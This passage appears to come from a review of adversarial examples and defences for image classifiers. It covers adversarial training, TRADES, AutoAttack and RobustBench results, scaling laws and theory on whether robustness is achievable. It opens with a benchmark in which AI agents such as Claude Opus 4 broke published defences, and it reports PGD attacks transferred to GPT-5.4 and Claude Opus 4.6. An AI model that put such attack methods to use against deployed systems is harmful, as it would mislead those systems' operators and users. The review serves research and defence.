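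Carlini, Rando and colleagues built the benchmark by narrowing 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software. The benchmark includes the 51 implementations that ran, which came from 46 papers. It also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which are real methods rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

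In the final version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions of the defences and 37% of the real ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones. Most of the improvement from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4 was therefore in handling disorganised research code.

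Some of the defences already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training. This probably did not inflate the scores much, since Carlini and colleagues found in the earlier version that giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely helped. They also caution that a success is not a definitive break, because some of their implementations are simplified. The models' age is now a bigger limitation, since both are several generations old by late 2026 and current agents would very likely score higher. Defences that have survived only because no expert has taken the time to attack them are less protected than they used to be.

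Many systems in use can be fooled without an adaptive attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on publicly available models to fool commercial models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

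## Adversarial training and the record of robust accuracy (2017 to 2026)

Adversarial training alters the training images to fool the network as it learns, and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, and it survived the tests that broke most other defences of its time. Nearly all networks that do well under strong attack today use some version of it.

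### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, a field that goes back to papers the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1939 and 1945. If training could bring this worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network on those images. In practice PGD only approximates the maximum, so the result comes without a guarantee.

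One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and discard the attacked images.

When the same picture comes up again, the attack starts afresh against the new weights.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and outputs "stop sign" if the score x₁ + 4x₂ is positive. A training image of a stop sign has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.05, so its score is 1.0. The budget allows PGD to change each input by at most 0.1, and each step moves it by 0.04. Both weights are positive, so the attack lowers both inputs. After two steps they are 0.72 and −0.03. A third step would take them to 0.68 and −0.07, outside the budget, so the projection moves them back to 0.70 and −0.05.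 The score is now 0.5, and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score), has risen from 0.31 to 0.47.

The update changes each weight in proportion to the attacked input. With a learning rate of 1, the first weight rises from 1 to 1.26 and the second falls from 4 to 3.98. An ordinary step on the unaltered example would have raised both, to 1.22 and 4.01. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse the second input's signal, which is only 0.05, so adversarial training starts to reduce the classifier's reliance on that input.

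Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM attack at a large budget, the network fit only the narrow set of images this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained a small network against PGD, it learned to give the same answer for every image, though it would have been accurate with ordinary training. Their main CIFAR-10 network, with layers ten times as wide as the standard design, reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial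 training.

Results on MNIST were much better. With a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the network had 98.8% clean accuracy and classified 89.3% of the digits correctly against a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated the compute used by a training step in forward passes (single runs of the network on an image). An ordinary step takes about three, one to compute the output and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the weights. Ten steps of PGD add about 20, because each needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the pixels. With the remaining calculations in their version of the method, the total is 27 passes, nine times as many as an ordinary step. By the same count, the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used bring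 the total to about 17, nearly six times as many.

### Balancing clean and robust accuracy

A network can fail on an attacked image because it already misclassifies the original, or because the original lies within ε of a decision boundary and the attack pushes it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error accordingly:

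robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the training objective. For every image it minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output for the clean image, f(x′) its output for an attacked version, and the maximum runs over all versions within the budget. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the clean and attacked outputs, whether or not the label is right. The attack used in training therefore searches for the x′ whose output differs most from that of x. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at x itself the difference is zero and so is the gradient.

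The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, using 20 steps of PGD for the test:

| Weight on the robustness term | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase in the weight raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. The second raises robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by more than 5. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. Theorists disagree about whether such a trade-off is unavoidable.

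With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under PGD, compared with 47.0% under the same attack for the network from Mądry and colleagues. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 reduced TRADES's accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, so the higher score was not due to the attack stopping too early.

Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that the second term does not use the label y. A network can therefore learn to give stable answers on unlabelled images, which made it easier to train on much more data.

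### A standard test

Researchers had chosen and tuned the attacks behind these figures themselves, a practice that had misled many others. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning:

- PGD with automatically adjusted steps, using the ordinary loss.
- The same attack with a loss based on the differences between logits, which does not change when all the logits are scaled up.
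- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that searches at random and uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to fool.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the test themselves, and if another attack is more effective, they list the lower accuracy beside the AutoAttack result. They exclude defences that have zero gradients, give random answers, or run an optimisation for every input, because no standard test works reliably on them. They concede that these rules could bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if reliable tests appear.

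AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square Attack lowers a network's accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, because such a drop is a sign of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after testing the k-winners-take-all defence. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 random starts reduced it further to 7.4%.

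### Did the gains hold?

The original result has held up well. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017, and RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed their model at 44.04% in April 2026, after years of researchers routinely testing new attacks on it. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the best attack on a separate list for this model was only 0.03 points more effective than the second best. TRADES fell a little further, from 56.6% to 53.08%.

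Later networks improved a good deal on both. These are selected entries from the same leaderboard, all for an L∞ budget of 8/255 except TRADES, which used a marginally smaller one:

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
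| 2020 | Larger network | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Same design | Extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Same design | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same study and have the same design. Adding images raised robust accuracy by almost 9 points and clean accuracy by almost 6, whereas changing the weight in TRADES raised one while lowering the other. The basic method has changed little, and the best networks are still trained on PGD attacks.

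The record for robust accuracy has not been broken for two years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 dated from 2024.

Some entries that appeared to beat these networks did not keep their scores. They took a finished, adversarially trained network and added a component to it:

| Component added | AutoAttack | After further attacks | Network without the component |
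|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record holder | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE, on a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse removes small deviations from the average in a network's internal values. Attackers got past it with BPDA, which replaces an unhelpful gradient with an estimate. The neural ODE defence passes the network's internal values through a differential equation designed to return to a stable state. Attackers computed adversarial examples on the network without the equation, then used them against the full defence. In all three cases, the corrected score is lower than that of the network without the added component, so the apparent gain in robustness came from how the defences were tested.

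At the bottom of the leaderboard, four published defences keep between 0% and 1.35%. The undefended network keeps 0%.

The best robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench in April 2026 had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. MeanSparse had seemed to raise the record to 44.78%, but further attacks reduced its score to 42.25%.

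The ImageNet leaderboard uses half the budget, 4/255. Bunzel reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the top model. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone, and the model uses MeanSparse, whose scores on the CIFAR leaderboards fell by 2 to 3 points under further attack. The true record on ImageNet may therefore be somewhat lower.

### How far more computing would go

Since larger networks and more images had helped so much, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could continue. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss:

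L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss, so it covers clean and attacked images together. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

A network with ten times as many weights reduces the first term by about 42%, and ten times as many images reduce the second by about 41%. Neither affects E, the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their trained networks:

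accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% that they report.

Image quality also matters. They measured it with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. For one of their best image generators, which has a distance of 1.76, E rises to 0.56, and the same conversion gives a plateau of about 84%.

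Choosing the network and dataset sizes with the formula improved results. The previous record holder had too many weights for the number of images it had learned from. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million. The network that set the new record has 366 million weights and processed 500 million training samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and the original photographs.

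Training the model took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times as many. That would take 25,000 AI chips of the 2024 generation about 3,000 years.

The height of the plateau is uncertain because the estimate extends the fitted curves far beyond any existing network and assumes the same family of networks and training method. A second formula, fitted to much the same runs, left a loss of 0.52, which converts to about 87% robust accuracy. The estimate of the computation required is stronger evidence that larger networks won't be enough. It would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude before enlarging these networks became practical, so substantial progress probably needs a better training method.

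### Attacked images that fool people too

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 each classified all of these attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

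Their average accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Some attacks had blurred an animal into the background. Others had added features of another animal, making a horse look like a dog, for example.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. On 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network.

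The often-quoted figure of 10% is the approximate human error rate on the full test. It assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which would give them an average accuracy of 90.46%. The 727 images judged invalid make up only 7.3% of the test set. The error rate is higher because people also make mistakes on images that still fit their label.

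The human figure is very close to the plateau the formula predicts, but the match is weak evidence. All three people belonged to the research team, nobody tested them on the other 7,371 images, and the predicted plateau could easily be a few points off. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the result does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

Even so, the study undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. On images of 32 × 32 pixels it sometimes does, at least when the attacker uses a robust network to compute the change. A network could then get a perfect score only by luck, and one that came close would be assigning some images their original labels even though people can no longer see what those labels describe. The training images may have the same problem, since Bartoldson and colleagues found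 that the weaker attack used in training can also make an image ambiguous.

However, most of the network's errors were real, since people could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images it misclassified. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the test for now, and designing attacks that preserve what the picture shows.

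### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually give the clean accuracy of the robust network without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. He compared them with the best ordinary model for each task and with ordinary models of the same or a similar design:

| Task and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss against the best ordinary model | Mean loss against a matched design |
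|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, because that model may have a better design and far more training data. The matched comparison is fairer but inexact, because for 94 of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same design and used the figure for a related one. Where he had an exact match, the mean loss in accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

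These averages also include many old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The CIFAR-10 record holder has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the undefended network on the same leaderboard, but it is larger and was trained on 300 million additional images. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. One such combination on the leaderboard has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

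A buyer deciding whether to accept the remaining loss of a few points of accuracy would compare the most robust network with the best ordinary model. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary model is right 99.5% of the time, and the most robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. A manufacturer would have to accept those mistakes every day in return for protection against attacks that may be rare.

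### What the training protects against

Robust networks also resist attacks they were not trained on, as long as the attacker stays within the perturbation budget. They are hardest to fool when the attacker cannot see the model. Zhang and colleagues computed PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and used them against a TRADES network, whose accuracy fell from 88.6% on clean images to 87.6%. Attacks computed on an adversarially trained network reduced it to 70.1%.

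Croce and colleagues compared a larger set of networks and reported that attacks on ordinary networks transfer strongly to robust ones, which is hard to reconcile with that small loss. A 2018 competition supports the more favourable view. It tested defences in a black-box setting against the five best attacks submitted, and a TRADES network beat about 2,000 other submissions. The average change needed to fool it was 11.4% larger than for the runner-up.

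Croce and colleagues also tested the RobustBench networks on images with common corruptions and on images similar to the training data but from other sources. Networks with higher robust accuracy generally classified these images more accurately, both before and after AutoAttack altered them. Training against L2 attacks improved accuracy on corrupted images the most.

L∞ training also had side effects. It made networks worse at recognising when an image belonged to none of their classes, and it protected some classes less than others, the deer class least of all.

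Adversarial training protects less well against changes outside the budget used in training. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues was trained with a budget of 0.3 and kept its accuracy up to that limit, but lost accuracy abruptly just beyond it. An L∞ budget also excludes many changes that an attacker could easily make. A sticker covering 5 × 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image alters only 75 of its 3,072 colour values, but it can change each by the full range, more than thirty times the usual budget. Croce and colleagues proposed adding a leaderboard for such patches, but the four adversarial leaderboards that Bunzel found in 2026 still covered only L∞ and L2 attacks. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

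Training on a wider range of attacks helps against only some variations of them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs partly covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks were robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in a colour scheme absent from the training data.

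Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether training on more data makes networks robust without adversarial training. They compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were colour changes, geometric patterns, inserted objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified an image it had previously got right.

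Across the 36 models, ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower. Much of this difference arose because models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times as much data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and ten times as many weights for a drop of 12.5. The choice of data seemed to matter more than the quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and failed on 10.3% of attacked images, a slightly lower share than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

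None of these attacks used gradients, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to PGD. Scale alone did not protect GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 from PGD attacks computed on other models.

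## Arguments that adversarial examples cannot be avoided (2018 to 2026)

As defences kept failing, theorists began to ask whether any classifier could resist small perturbations, and from 2018 several of them proved limits on how robust a classifier can be. Each proof relies on assumptions about the data, the attacker or the training. Much of the debate since has been about whether real images and trained networks meet those assumptions.

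### Concentration of measure

The geometric argument uses concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions. In such a distribution, almost every point lies close to any region that holds a noticeable share of the probability.

Suppose a classifier's inputs are points whose coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it gets wrong only the 1% whose first coordinate is below −2.33. An attacker can move any other point into that region by changing only its first coordinate. Half of all points have a first coordinate below 0, so they are at most 2.33 from an error, and 99% of points are within 4.65 of one.

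These distances are the same in 3 dimensions and in 3,072, but a typical point is longer in 3,072 because every coordinate adds to its length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. In that many dimensions, a typical point has a length of about 55 and two random points are about 78 apart, so a change of 2.33 is only about 4% of a typical point's length.

Moving the errors elsewhere does not help the defender. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, a region with a flat boundary has the least probability within any given distance of it, among all regions with the same probability. If the error region has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the points within a distance η of it have a total probability of at least Φ(a + η). For an error rate of 1%, a is −2.33, so the points within a distance of 2.33 of an error have a total probability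 of at least Φ(0), or one half.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The data spread out over many dimensions, as these points do.
2. The classifier makes at least a few errors.
3. Therefore most points are close, relative to their length, to a point that the classifier gets wrong.

### Spheres, generators and cubes

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the argument on artificial data. The points lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere each point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

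They then ran PGD with a different projection that kept each point on its own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. The attack still found errors, on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on this distance that holds for every classifier of the spheres. If a classifier has an error rate of μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the limit. Three networks of very different sizes all came close to it.

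The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Such a classifier is easy to write down for the spheres, since it only has to measure a point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the link between errors and vulnerability from spheres to any data with concentration of measure.

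In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of d random normal numbers into an image. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and no class holds more than half of the images, then over 80% of images are within 2L of an image with a different label. On the same scale, a typical image has a length of at least √(d − 1). The generator could also have produced the altered image, so the result applies to perfect classifiers and human viewers too.

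"Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier" (2018) uses a generator trained on CIFAR-10 to calculate that an attacker can change the label of a quarter of all images by altering each by at most 10% of its length (the norm of its pixel vector). An adversarially trained network reached the same failure rate with changes of 0.2%, and an ordinary network with changes of 0.02%. Even the adversarially trained network could therefore be fooled by changes about 50 times smaller than the theorem's bound.

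Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made an assumption about density instead. They treated an image as a point in a cube, with every colour value between 0 and 1, and considered a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

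1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube.

For a class that fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and a budget of ε = 1 reaches 99.97% of its images. The guarantee weakens quickly as the images become less spread out. If they filled only half the range of each of 3,072 colour values, U would be 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, which is about ten times the L2 change that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows.

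The same formula holds for L∞ budgets, but it is much weaker there. At 8/255 it gives a negative probability even when U is 1, so it gives no useful bound for the standard benchmark. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this is not a flaw in the proof, because some regions of the cube nearly match the bound. A tighter version gives a stronger result when a class takes up a very small part of the cube.

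Shafahi and colleagues also examined the common belief that more pixels make images easier to attack. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels multiplies the number of inputs but leaves the limit on robustness unchanged relative to the length of the image vector. The variety of the images seemed to matter more. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs and doubled MNIST digits have 3,136, yet CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

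### Natural images do not fill the space

The obvious objection to these arguments is that photographs are nothing like random points in a cube, since nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 dimensions by one measure and 20 by another, out of 3,072.

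Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They call such data concentrated, which is a different idea from concentration of measure. The images that a classifier assigns robustly to a class must lie at least a distance ε inside the surface of that class's region. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so these images must fit into the very small volume that remains.

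Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier exists if the classes are concentrated in small volumes and are far enough apart. Small volumes alone are not enough because two classes could share one. The classifier assigns to each class every point within ε of the region where that class's images lie. In one of their examples, a class is concentrated around a single point on a sphere, with no upper limit on its density. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples in this case, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly. Both results are correct and do not conflict, because they concern different data. Pal and colleagues prove that the classifier exists but give no general way to find it.

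Other researchers measured how much concentration of measure limits robustness on real datasets. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for a region that contains a fixed share of the images, representing a classifier's errors, and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. If few other images are that close, geometry does not prevent a classifier with that error rate from being robust on most other images. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among regions with flat boundaries and found better ones. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they raised the robust accuracy known to be compatible with the geometry from about 82% to over 93%. The best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

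Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

These measurements are strong evidence that concentration of measure is not the main reason present networks fail. They do not show that 93% is achievable, because nobody has trained a classifier whose errors fall in the regions found. The search also ignored the labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows are essential for estimating the limit. Accounting for them could lower that limit.

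Human vision is a counterexample to any claim that every classifier must fail, because people recognise objects well and changes too small to notice do not normally alter what they see. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust, a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs cannot describe natural photographs. However, Pal and colleagues assume human robustness without measuring it. Some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 do mislead people, and nobody can run a white-box attack on a person. Human vision is convincing evidence against the claim that imperceptible changes must fool every classifier, but we can't infer from it how high robust accuracy on a given benchmark could go.

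### A conflict with accuracy

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be less accurate on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which a robust classifier must be less accurate. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

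With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature's sign matches the label only 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier must use this average to exceed 95% accuracy. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by that amount, which shifts the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side and makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature has a size of 1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

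Tsipras and colleagues proved that no way of combining the features avoids the conflict. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy under this attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so a classifier with only 1% errors must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. When the strong feature is right, the attack makes the weak features disagree with it in the same way. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, so it follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and is wrong. At best, it is right on a fifth of the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, which is 19% of all examples.

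Lowering clean accuracy to 96% raises the limit on robust accuracy to 76%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both. More training data would not help, because the conflict between the two comes from the data distribution.

### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap as these artificial ones do. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, on the 0-to-1 scale:

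| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

A handful of duplicate or very noisy images were left out of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Test images were at least as far from training images of other classes as training images of different classes were from each other.

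If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each image to the nearest class, and moving an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. In CIFAR-10, r is about 27 brightness steps, more than three times the usual attack limit of 8. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods, not the images themselves, cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

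This answers Tsipras and colleagues only for the standard benchmarks. Their theorem requires overlapping classes, and normal distributions always overlap because their tails never end. But the classifier in the reply requires access to every image that could belong to each class. With only 50,000 training images, the one closest to a picture in pixel values is often a poor guide to what the picture shows. Yang and colleagues also note that closer pairs of images from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in the data.

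Separation between photographs also does not establish what the altered images show. The classifier in the proof would get a perfect score for keeping the original label, even on the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid.

### Data, network size and computing time

Other researchers accept that robust classifiers exist but argue that they are harder to learn. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a problem with two normally distributed classes in which a single training example is enough for high clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input. They proved this for their artificial data, not for photographs.

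Experiments with real networks support this. When Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially, it classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce this kind of overfitting to the training images, raised the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% under the same attack. A shortage of data would also explain why adding millions of images helped so much.

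Network size may be a further obstacle. Well-separated classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists, and a moderately large network can be robust on its training data. But *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some separated data, robustness on new examples requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the images vary in only k dimensions, the growth is exponential in k. By the estimate of Salvatore and colleagues, k would be about 20 instead of 3,072, which would make the requirement far less demanding, though the theorem does not specify how fast the exponential grows.

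Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's 2021 law of robustness relates a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data. A network needs roughly n weights to fit n training examples, but roughly n·d weights, where d is the number of input dimensions, to fit them with a function that changes only slowly between them. With p weights, the function's steepest slope is at least about √(n·d/p). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n is 50,000 and n·d is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 weights could fit the labels, but its steepest slope would be at least about √3,072, or 55, times what a network with 154 million weights could achieve.

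The law assumes noisy labels, a network that fits them with an error below the noise level, and data with concentration of measure. It sets a minimum size for a smooth fit, but a network above that size is not necessarily smooth. If the effective dimension of the images is 20, n·d falls to one million, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with many more weights than that are still easy to fool.

Finding a robust classifier could also take too much computing time. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and can be identified from a reasonable amount of data. An accurate but fragile classifier is easy to find for this task, but no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through statistical averages can find the robust one. This class of algorithms is broad and includes many standard methods. However, they designed the task to be hard, and the proof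 gives no reason to think that recognising road signs or tumours is similar.

### Ordinary training and fragile solutions

Ordinary training may produce a fragile network even when the same network could learn a robust solution. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a simpler network for the two spheres, which adds up the squares of the 500 coordinates with a learned coefficient for each. The network classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. It learned such a solution with unlimited training data, but with a million examples, well over half of the coefficients fell outside that range, even though the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out on a typical point, and an attacker looks for the rare points where they do not.

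They also started the network from a perfect solution and continued with ordinary training. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training aims to reduce the average loss, and moving coefficients out of the safe range could reduce the loss on typical points while worsening performance on points that almost never occur.

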